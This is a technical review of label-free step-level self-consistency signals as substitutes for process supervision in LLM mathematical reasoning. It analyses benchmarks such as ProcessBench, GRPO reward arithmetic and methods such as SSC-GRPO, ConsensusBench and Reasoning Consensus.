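# Step-level self-consistency signals as label-free substitutes for process supervision

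## Answer voting, process supervision and how step checking is scored

Process supervision trains or checks a language model by giving feedback on each step of a solution, instead of on the final answer alone. The feedback normally comes from people who read the steps, or from procedures that need the correct answer in advance. Having people read steps is expensive, and many problems have no known answer. Researchers have therefore looked for label-free substitutes, which use neither human step labels nor known answers. These signals come from the model's own behaviour: how far several sampled solutions agree at an intermediate point, how often continuations of a partial solution reach the same answer, how uncertain the model is while it writes a step, and how it responds when asked whether the step is right.

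A step is one segment of a written solution, such as a calculation or an inference. It is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whether or not the final answer is right. A model can write an invalid step consistently and a valid one rarely, so a low score from a label-free signal may mean that the step is wrong or just unusual.

### Sampled solutions and the vote over answers

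A language model prompted to reason writes intermediate steps before its answer, a format known as chain of thought. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The model might call the numerator x, write the denominator as 3x − 7, set x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, multiply out to 5x = 6x − 14 and get x = 14. Because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, a second run may take another route, or may mistakenly write 5x = 6x − 7 and get 7. Each run is called a rollout.

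Self-consistency uses this randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled m rollouts for a problem, read the final answer aᵢ from each, and took a majority vote by returning the answer a that maximises the count Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a). They hypothesised that correct reasoning, even when it varies, agrees in its final answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The method needed no labels or further training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single solution generated by choosing the most likely word each time, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 rollouts. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

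The vote counts only final answers, so two rollouts that end in 14 carry equal weight even if one contains two mistakes that cancelled out. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the whole rollout, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the unweighted vote. Different rollouts had similar probabilities, and the team inferred that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. This was an early reason to doubt signals built on a model's own probabilities, although it concerns whole solutions from 2022 models, and single steps may behave differently.

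Voting also needs answers that a program can match. Wang and colleagues noted that the method could extend to open-ended text if someone found a good measure of whether two outputs agree. Any method that compares intermediate statements across rollouts needs such a measure.

### Human step labels and the process reward model

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked human labellers to rate each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used it to train a process reward model (PRM), a language model that reads a solution and estimates, after the last word of each step, the probability that the step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of about 0.77, and if one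 of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08.

The team tested the PRM by having it choose one of many rollouts for each problem and grading that rollout's final answer. The chosen answer was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. An outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right, did slightly better than majority voting. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of rollouts. On newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 rollouts per question, the PRM scored 72.9% and voting scored 61.3%. On the AMC contest questions among them, the PRM scored 53.2% and voting scored 32.8%.

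So the human step labels provided information that counting answers does not. The comparison with outcome supervision is less clean because the two reward models had different training sets. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and process supervision still performed better. Earlier work by Uesato and others had found little difference in final performance between the two methods on grade-school problems. All of these experiments grade final answers, so they provide only indirect evidence that a PRM finds invalid steps.

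The labels also reflect more than a step's validity. A negative label means that a step is "incorrect or unreasonable", and a neutral one can mark a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. A PRM trained on PRM800K therefore learns partly what follows logically and partly what a sensible solver would do next. Labelling also stops at the first incorrect step. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that current reasoning models often notice and repair an earlier mistake, and that PRM800K has no labels for the steps after it.

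To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In their simulated tests, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. Labelling takes much longer for harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 500 hours of human work on 1,860 steps for a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, or about 16 minutes per step including reviews. The cheaper sources of labels that Gan and colleagues list are automated judges and Monte Carlo estimates, which score a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the known answer.

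### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Rewards for solutions or steps can also train the model that writes them, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the model writes a group of rollouts, and each rollout receives a reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of rollout i as Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/std, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every word of a rollout shares its advantage, so a valid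 step in a failed rollout becomes less likely along with the mistake. If all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and, as Gan and colleagues point out, the model learns nothing from the problem. Step-level rewards are one proposed remedy. GRPO also makes it easy to compare solutions without labels, because each group already contains several solutions to the same problem, and some methods replace the known answer with a majority vote over the group.

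### ProcessBench and PRMBench

A signal's ability to find invalid steps has to be tested separately from its effect on accuracy. The usual test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two being olympiad-level collections. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because these models divide their text very differently, the team used another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to re-insert the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph held one logically complete step.

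Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, with a reference solution to consult. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. If no three of up to five annotators agreed, the team dropped the solution, which happened in about 30% of cases. Zheng and colleagues concede that the dropped solutions may include the especially hard ones, so the benchmark probably favours errors that experts can agree on.

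The checker must output the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Later steps do not count, because it is debatable whether they are correct. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra after that point may be valid but still give a wrong result.

The score is the F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and b the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Then

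F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

A checker with a = 40% and b = 90% scores 2 × 40 × 90/130, or about 55%, whereas an ordinary average would give 65%. A checker that passes everything has a = 0% and b = 100%, so its F1 is zero, although its ordinary average would be 50%. Real models come close to this failure. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model not specially trained as a checker, passed 96.3% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 31.7.

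The two accuracies are worth reading separately when the checker is a label-free signal. If the signal reacts to unusual steps, it should wrongly flag error-free solutions that take a rare route, which lowers b. If it misses mistakes that the model makes habitually, a falls. A low value of a can also mean that the checker detected an error but placed it at the wrong step, since the benchmark gives no credit for a near miss.

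Many PRMs and most label-free signals produce a number for each step, so scoring them also requires a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the MATH part instead, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tuned both the scoring rule and the cut-off on GSM8K. Small differences between papers' results therefore mean little. A label-free signal scored this way also relies on labels to set its cut-off, even if it used none to compute its scores.

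*PRMBench* (2025) tests PRMs on every step of a solution, in three categories: simplicity (which covers flaws such as redundant steps), soundness and sensitivity. A language model inserted the errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and Pandit and colleagues caution that these errors may not resemble the mistakes models make unprompted.

### What supervised checkers and strong judges score

The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores, with the average over the four sources in the last column. A judge here is a general language model prompted to find the first error.

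| Checker | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (2024) | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | PRM, automatic labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | PRM, automatic labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | PRM that writes an analysis | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
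| GPT-4o (2024) | judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | judge, vote over 8 samples | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (2024) | judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

A process reward model (PRM) trained on automatically generated labels can outperform one trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose labels combine Monte Carlo estimates with judgments distilled from another model, scores 17 points higher than a PRM of the same size trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. *SCAN* (2025) lists 1.5 million training samples for the Qwen model and 264,000 for the PRM800K one. The Qwen model still misses errors more often than it wrongly flags correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, it locates 55.2% of errors and passes 83.0% of flawless solutions.

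Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has the highest ProcessBench score among PRMs, at 78.3, and Pandit and colleagues called it the state of the art in October 2025. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that judges each step after reading the earlier and later steps, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It scores 75.8 on ProcessBench, and the paper claims a lead of 5.4 points over a PRM that scores 70.4. The paper's table also lists GenPRM-7B at 74.3 and omits both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, so 75.8 is a good result for a model of its size but not a record.

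The o1-mini score needs more careful reading because it dates from December 2024. Zhang and colleagues still show it at the top in 2026, but every judge in their ProcessBench comparison is a 2024 model, and current judges very likely do better. Hard2Verify offers some support for this. Its checkers have to find the first error in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and on the same F1 measure GPT-5 scored 69.7 while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored only 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scores 58.0 on ProcessBench, fell to 2.5, and Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers on Hard2Verify mark nearly every step as correct. A good ProcessBench score is therefore evidence about checking solutions as difficult as those in ProcessBench, written by models of the same generation.

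A checker's F1 on ProcessBench is also a limited guide to how useful it is for choosing answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) compared several PRMs on both measures. When a Mistral model wrote the solutions to MATH problems, Skywork-PRM-7B gave higher accuracy than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in all three test-time set-ups, despite an F1 of 47.2 against 77.1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. When a Qwen model wrote the solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave higher accuracy in two of the three. Better final answers are therefore weak evidence that a signal has located the invalid steps, whether or not the signal is label-free.

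## The argument that agreement can stand in for validity

Voting over final answers treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Label-free step checking often applies the same idea to intermediate steps. If most samples reach the same intermediate result, the step behind it is probably valid, and a step that no other sample supports is probably a mistake. This works only if the steps the model samples most often tend to be the ones that follow from the problem.

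### Four properties of a step

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria that researchers use to grade steps and found the terminology highly unstandardised. For agreement signals, four properties need separate names:

- validity: whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps
- usefulness: how likely a solver is to reach the right answer after writing the step
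- commonness: the share of samples that contain the step, or one with the same meaning
- confidence: how probable the model finds the step

A step's validity depends only on the problem and the text so far. Its usefulness also depends on which solver finishes the solution, since a strong solver may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good one. To test how far the two properties coincide, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labelled steps from PRM800K by whether any sampled continuation reached the known answer, then compared these labels with the human ones. Accuracy was between 61% and 67% for all seven models used to write the continuations, and labels from a 32B general model were slightly less accurate than those from a 1.5B mathematics model. *SCAN* also concludes that such labels measure the potential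 of the model that completes the solution.

The difference carries over to PRMs trained on the labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampled continuations and once with a 72B model as judge. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the continuation labels scored 40.1 and the one trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5, both well below the PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. When the three PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed by small margins, with accuracies of 65.9% for continuation labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels.

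Commonness and confidence both describe the model that writes the samples. Lee and Hockenmaier list two usual measures of confidence, the entropy of the next-word distribution and the probability of the most likely next word. People who use these measures assume that a more confident step is more likely to be right. With enough samples, a step's commonness approaches the model's total probability for all wordings with the same meaning. Confidence is usually measured for one wording after one prefix, so it can be high for a rare step and low for a common one.

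### The discount example

An invented example separates the four properties. An item costs 80 after a 20% discount, and a model writes eight solutions to find the original price. Five write "20% of 80 is 16, so the price was 96". The other three write "0.8p = 80, so p = 100". The discount applies to the original price, so 100 is right and the five solutions contain an invalid step.

The invalid step has 5/8 support and the valid one 3/8, so a vote returns 96. The entropy over the two readings is −(5/8)log₂(5/8) − (3/8)log₂(3/8), or about 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two readings. This high value correctly indicates that the model's samples are split on this problem, but it can't identify the wrong reading, because swapping the counts leaves the entropy unchanged. If all eight samples make the same error, the entropy is zero and the invalid step has full support.

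The model's confidence in a step can also differ from the share of samples that contain it. All five samples containing "20% of 80 is 16" reached 96, so after that sentence the model probably gives the invalid conclusion a probability near 1, although only 5/8 of the samples contain it. The model was uncertain earlier, when it chose a method. The valid step can be worded in several ways, such as "80 ÷ 0.8" or "p − 0.2p = 80", and each gets only part of the probability.

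The invalid step has zero usefulness if the model always stops at 96. A model that checks its work would find that 20% off 96 leaves 76.80 and might start again. One labelling rule that Zhang and colleagues tried counts a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the known answer. If a quarter of continuations start again and reach that answer, the rule would pass this invalid step about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸).

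"20% of 80 is 16" is a true statement. The mistake is the inference that 16 is the amount the shop took off. A method that compares values finds 16 in five solutions and nothing in the other three that contradicts it. The first conflict it finds is between 96 and 100, the final answers, which an ordinary vote already compares.

### The four premises

Some evidence connects agreement with validity. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, make the most explicit case for expecting this connection. They collected wrong solutions from two small Qwen models and used a much larger model to locate the faulty step. When the fault was a factual mistake, the larger model rewrote the fact as a separate question, which the small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that the small model has usually learned the fact but gets it wrong because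 of the surrounding reasoning, so comparing the solution with other samples should expose the error.

That conclusion holds only if the other samples avoid the slip, and they all start from the same problem. A model that knows a 20% discount leaves 80% of the price may still misread the question five times out of eight. In Hu and colleagues' own data, adding irrelevant conditions to GSM8K problems lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1%, and every rollout on such a problem would have the same distraction in its prompt. Success on the isolated question is therefore weak evidence that errors will differ between samples.

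The full argument from agreement to validity needs four premises:

1. Corresponding steps can be matched across samples.
2. Valid solutions share intermediate results, while errors scatter.
3. An invalid step changes something that the method compares.
4. The link between agreement and validity survives training on it.

A method that only checks finished solutions can do without the fourth.

Matching is already difficult in the discount example, where nothing in "0.8p = 80" corresponds to "20% of 80 is 16" because the two solutions organise the problem differently. The premise would be false if careful readers often disagreed about which steps correspond in a pair of solutions, or if most valid steps had no counterpart in the other samples. Low agreement would then reflect the choice of route or how the method splits the text into steps. Rule-based matching of intermediate values gave no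 useful training signal at any of the three model sizes in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), which is discouraging.

The claim about shared results and scattered errors has two halves, and a simple calculation shows how they interact. Suppose a sample takes a valid step with probability p, divided evenly among m valid forms, and otherwise makes one of k equally likely errors. Each valid form then has probability p/m and each error (1 − p)/k. Agreement ranks the valid forms higher only if

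p > m/(m + k).

In the discount example, m and k are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2, while p, estimated from the samples, is about 3/8. If the five mistaken samples had given five different wrong prices, the threshold would have been 1/6 and the same model would have passed easily. Drawing 800 samples instead of eight would not help, because it would only measure the same proportions more precisely.

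The threshold is higher when a problem has several valid solutions. Another solver might reason that 80 is four fifths of the price, so one fifth is 20 and the price is 100. This reasoning is sound, but the 20 appears nowhere in the algebraic solution. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, avoids this difficulty by assuming that each problem has exactly one correct line of reasoning. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) make a weaker and more believable claim in *ConsensusBench*, that correct solutions typically pass through the same few checkpoints.

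Independent step labels would refute the premise if they showed that invalid steps have about as much support as valid ones on the same problems. Two results are partial evidence against it. For a model that Yan and colleagues did not use to build their checkpoints, a correct solution covered more checkpoints than an incorrect one only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. *sGPO* (2026) reports more than 5,000 problems that an agreement measure rated as within a model's reach even though none of the model's eight samples was correct.

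The third premise fails when a step is wrong but everything the method compares still looks right. Suppose a ninth sample writes "20% off means 20 off, so the price was 80 + 20 = 100". This invalid inference gives the right answer only because the original price happens to be 100. Its two results, 20 and 100, match those of the sound solution by fifths, so a method that compares values would count the two solutions as agreeing, though one that compares the stated reasons might separate them. The premise would be false for a given method if a large share of the steps that people mark invalid left every compared item unchanged.

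Such cases can occur even in solutions with right answers. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that a language-model judge rated 6.6% of the steps in those solutions as wrong. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared whole right-answer solutions and found unsound reasoning in 22% of those most similar to their peers and 35% of those least similar. Unusual solutions were more often faulty, but similarity to other samples was far from a guarantee of sound reasoning.

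Training on agreement adds a different risk because it changes the samples used to measure agreement. Suppose GRPO rewards the majority answer in the discount example. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each of the five wrong solutions gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the three right ones about −1.29. If repeated updates lead the model to make the same mistake in all eight solutions, agreement reaches its maximum while validity falls to zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) acknowledges that a majority-vote reward reinforces agreement whether or not the agreed answer is correct.

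A training run would falsify the fourth premise if agreement kept rising while independently judged step validity stayed flat or fell. Rising agreement alone can't test the premise, because agreement would rise whether the model's steps were becoming more valid or only more uniform. Rewards based on a model's own behaviour seem more fragile in practice, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found GRPO stable across rollout counts where such rewards were not.

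### What supervision the methods use

Many methods described as intrinsic, free or self-consistent use known answers at some point. Yang and colleagues make this point more generally about learned reward models, which can enrich a target without changing its original source. An experiment that uses known answers can show that agreement adds something, but not that it replaces supervision.

Hu and colleagues' method, SSC-GRPO, is a good test case because they describe it as requiring only the model's internal knowledge. The model judges whether each other rollout supports a step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0), and the method adds up these verdicts. However, it weights verdicts from rollouts with right answers by 0.8 and those from rollouts with wrong answers by 0.2. In the discount example, if the model judges every rollout correctly, four other rollouts with wrong answers support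 the conclusion "the price was 96" and three with right answers contradict it. The step's raw score is 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.6. With equal weights of 1, the score would be 4 − 3 = +1, so the invalid step gets a negative score only because the weights depend on the known answer.

Other agreement methods filter rollouts by whether their answers are correct. Son and colleagues give their similarity bonus only to rollouts with correct answers, because wrong rollouts can also resemble one another. Yan and colleagues build their checkpoints from rollouts that passed an answer check. GPT-5.2 extracts the shared statements, so the smaller models trained on these checkpoints also benefit from a stronger model.

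Confidence scores can also depend on a known answer. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a step by the probability the model gives the verified answer after that step, and explains that using the model's own answer would measure self-consistency instead. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how much a step raises the probability of the known answer relative to a wrong one.

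Three further methods need answer labels but no step labels. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step in a solution by whether the final answer is right. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives step scores from an implicit PRM, a model trained to judge whole solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, which rewards a checker for a correct verdict on the whole solution. TIPS scores 85.2 on ProcessBench, above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

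An unsupervised PRM needs neither kind of label. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train one from the probabilities a language model gives to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step. This signal relies on the model's judgement and does not compare intermediate results across samples, so it needs a defence other than the four premises.

In the table, "none" refers only to the signal and its use in training. The underlying language model may have learned from problems with known answers before these methods were applied.

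| Signal | Example | What the score uses | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over final answers | Majority-vote reward in *Don't Peek at the Answer* | Most frequent answer in the group | None |
| Model's own step verdicts | Gadetsky and colleagues | Probability of a "correct" or "incorrect" mark | None |
| Agreement on steps | Hu and colleagues | Support from other rollouts, weighted by their answers | Known final answers |
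| Similarity of whole solutions | Son and colleagues | Similarity to the group, rewarded only with a right answer | Known final answers |
| Shared checkpoints | Yan and colleagues | Statements that right-answer rollouts have in common | Known final answers and a stronger model |
| Success of continuations | Zhang and colleagues | Whether continuations reach the known answer | Known final answers, plus a 72B judge in the filtered version |
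| Change in confidence | *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Probability of the verified answer after each step | Known final answers |
| FreePRM | Sun and colleagues | Final-answer label copied to every step | Known final answers |
| Implicit PRM | Yuan and colleagues | Step scores from a whole-solution reward model | Known final answers |
| TIPS | Fan and colleagues | Reward for judging the whole solution correctly | Known final answers |

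## Agreement on intermediate statements across samples

The most direct way to extend voting to steps is to take a statement from one solution and count how many other solutions support it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales did this for factual text in 2023 with SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses to a prompt and treats statements on which they disagree as likely fabrications, without using an outside source of facts. Reasoning steps are harder to compare than facts such as dates in a biography, because a step may depend on definitions and results from earlier in its own solution. For example, "x = 20" may be valid in a solution where x is the discount and wrong in one where x is the price.

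### Scoring each step against the other rollouts

Hu and colleagues adapt SelfCheckGPT to GRPO in SSC-GRPO, which splits each of eight rollouts into steps. The model being trained compares each step with the reasoning in each of the other seven rollouts, without their final answers, and gives a verdict of "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". If every rollout has ten steps, a group needs 560 verdicts. A step's score r is the weighted sum of its seven verdicts, with more weight given to rollouts whose answers are correct, as in the earlier discount calculation.

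The score then rescales the advantage A that GRPO gives to the whole rollout. Each step's advantage is A × w, where

w = clip(1 + sgn(A) × λ × (r − mean)/std, 1 − ε, 1 + ε).

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the steps of the same rollout, with λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2. In the earlier GRPO example with two successes in eight rollouts, a step one standard deviation above its rollout's mean would get an advantage of +1.82 instead of +1.73 in a successful rollout, and −0.55 instead of −0.58 in a failed one.

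These adjustments are small. They shift some of the credit between steps but never change the sign of the advantage, which depends on whether the rollout's final answer matched the known one. A step that other rollouts contradict still becomes more likely if its own rollout reached the right answer, and a valid, well-supported step in a failed rollout still becomes less likely. A step would have to lie four standard deviations from the mean to reach the clip, which is impossible in a rollout with fewer than 17 steps.

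Because steps are scored relative to their own rollout, a neutral verdict can also have an effect. If nine steps of a rollout have support and the tenth is valid but appears in no other rollout, the tenth scores 0 and falls below the mean. Hu and colleagues argue that a missed match leaves training equivalent to ordinary GRPO. This is true if every step in the rollout gets the same score, but a single missed match lowers that step's relative score.

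### What the step scores add to GRPO

The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks, four in mathematics and three that test for factual errors. SEED-GRPO, the strongest of the competing methods on average, reweights whole rollouts by semantic entropy. The last column leaves out AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two competition sets of 30 problems each.

| Model | GRPO | SEED-GRPO | SSC-GRPO | Gain over GRPO | Gain without AIME |
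|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.77 | 45.46 | 47.26 | +3.49 | +0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.27 | 64.98 | 65.99 | +1.72 | +1.06 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.25 | 44.01 | 45.51 | +2.26 | +1.16 |

Hu and colleagues highlight gains of 1.80, 1.01 and 1.50 points over SEED-GRPO. The gains over plain GRPO are larger, but they depend heavily on AIME, where a single problem moves the seven-benchmark average by almost half a point. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13 problems after SSC-GRPO and 8 after GRPO, and the five extra problems account for 2.4 points of its 3.49-point gain. Without the AIME sets, all three models gain about one point over GRPO.

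Making the agreement signal stronger reduced accuracy. With λ at 0.2 instead of 0.05, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 82.8% on MATH-500, below the 84.8% it reached with plain GRPO. With neither scaling nor clipping, it scored 76.0%, below its 78.0% before training, and Hu and colleagues describe this run as a collapse. This is probably because, without these limits, a step that scores far enough below its rollout's mean gets a negative weight, so training discourages it even when the rollout's answer is right. Agreement helped here only as a slight correction to a reward based on known answers. The paper estimates that it also added about 40% to the run time, and the timings for the two Qwen models show increases of 43% and 46%.

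Hu and colleagues repeated their error analysis on Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training. Context-sensitive errors, where the model gets a fact wrong in its solution but right when asked separately, fell from 22.76% of all solutions to 16.90%. Knowledge gaps, where it gets the fact wrong both times, fell from 3.80% to 3.18%. Contradictions of the problem or of earlier steps rose slightly, from 7.12% to 7.68%. These changes are roughly what one would expect if agreement mainly catches slips. In one of the paper's examples, untrained Qwen3-4B-Base lists the proper divisors of 220 correctly but adds them up to 304 instead of 284, a mistake that other samples would probably not repeat.

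The evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison has no figures for plain GRPO, which would also reduce errors by rewarding right answers. The test that added irrelevant conditions to GSM8K problems, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.1%, also lacks these figures. The error analysis counts any solution with a right answer as correct without inspecting its steps, so it can't show whether invalid steps became rarer in those solutions.

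A separate test compared the model's verdicts with those of GPT-4.1 on pairs taken from real rollouts. GPT-4.1 agreed with 95% of the "entailment" verdicts from Qwen3-4B-Base and 97% of those from the Instruct model. It agreed with only 71% and 76% of their "contradiction" verdicts, although both models had exceeded 94% on SNLI, a standard set of everyday sentence pairs. More than a fifth of the contradiction verdicts, which should expose bad steps, were therefore doubtful. Even perfect verdicts would only establish whether one rollout supports a step in another, not whether the step is valid.

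### Checkpoints from correct solutions

Yan and colleagues avoid comparing every pair of rollouts by deciding in advance which statements matter. To build ConsensusBench, they collected solutions from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept problems with at least three correct ones. After extracting the shared claims, GPT-5.2 wrote each in several forms. The team removed claims that merely restated the problem and favoured those with numbers or formulas. The result is 5,577 problems with an average of 6.8 checkpoints each. A new solution's score is its coverage:

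coverage = checkpoints found in the solution / all checkpoints for the problem.

The 63% figure given earlier for how often a right-answer solution has higher coverage than a wrong-answer one is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC. The three tested models that helped build the checkpoints scored between 65.5% and 76.9%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the published averages imply that solutions cover about 74% of the checkpoints when the answer is right and 58% when it is wrong. None of these figures measures whether a particular step is valid, because the test uses only final answers.

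Coverage also depends on how a model writes. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both answered 95% of the problems correctly, but their coverage was 86.3% and 73.6%, respectively. Yan and colleagues take such differences as a sign that current models could reason better. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 wrote some of the source solutions and extracted all the checkpoints, so its phrasing and habits match them better.

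Adding text to a solution can only raise its coverage or leave it unchanged, so an extra invalid step is not penalized. A solution to the discount problem could argue for 96, then reach 100 instead, and still cover every checkpoint.

Yan and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model with this score, using GRPO and its variant DAPO. One reward averaged answer accuracy and coverage, another took the higher of the two, and a third scheme rewarded only coverage in the first epoch and only answer accuracy afterwards. The table shows accuracy on the ConsensusBench test set.

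| Model and algorithm | Answers only | Average of both | Higher of the two | Coverage, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 73.4 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 73.2 |
| 1.7B, DAPO | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 73.0 |
| 4B, GRPO | 83.0 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 78.2 |
| 4B, DAPO | 84.1 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| 8B, GRPO | 81.7 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| 8B, DAPO | 85.1 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 89.7 |

Coverage improved accuracy in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and taking the higher score helped every time. Much of the large improvement at 8B was a recovery on easy problems. GSM8K supplies 1,212 of the 1,707 test problems, and after plain GRPO the 8B model scored only 79.1% on it, well below the 4B model's 92.1%. On MATH-500, the same 8B model went from 76.0% to 73.2%, 74.4% and 76.6% under the three schemes.

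High coverage after training also did not ensure high accuracy. When coverage was the only reward, the 4B model trained with DAPO reached its highest coverage, 79.8%, but its accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 84.1% when the reward depended only on answers. Part of this drop may come from solutions that never give an answer, a risk that Yan and colleagues mention. When the reward was the average of the coverage and answer scores, solutions to easy MATH-500 problems grew from 357 to 2,219 tokens while accuracy stayed at 76.7%. On hard problems, solutions grew from 1,761 to 5,755 tokens and accuracy rose from 41.8% to 46.3%.

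### Merging solutions into one graph

A method without known answers has to count support from both right and wrong solutions. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with twelve solutions per question, three from each of four open models. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, turns each solution into a graph that links every step to its premises. The method groups steps from different solutions by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). Qwen3.8-27B then checks which steps in each group make the same claim and merges them.

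The share of solutions that contain a merged step is its attestation. To choose an answer, the method also takes account of the premises:

weight of a step = attestation × average weight of its best-supported set of premises.

A fact taken from the question has no premises, so its weight equals its attestation. If 8 of 12 solutions contain a step and its premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The method selects the answer with the highest weight. Weights shrink along a chain of reasoning. If a chain starts from a fact found in all 12 solutions and each of the next three steps has an attestation of 8/12, those steps have weights of 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30. A step may therefore have a low weight only because it comes late in the chain, so attestation is the better measure of agreement on a single step.

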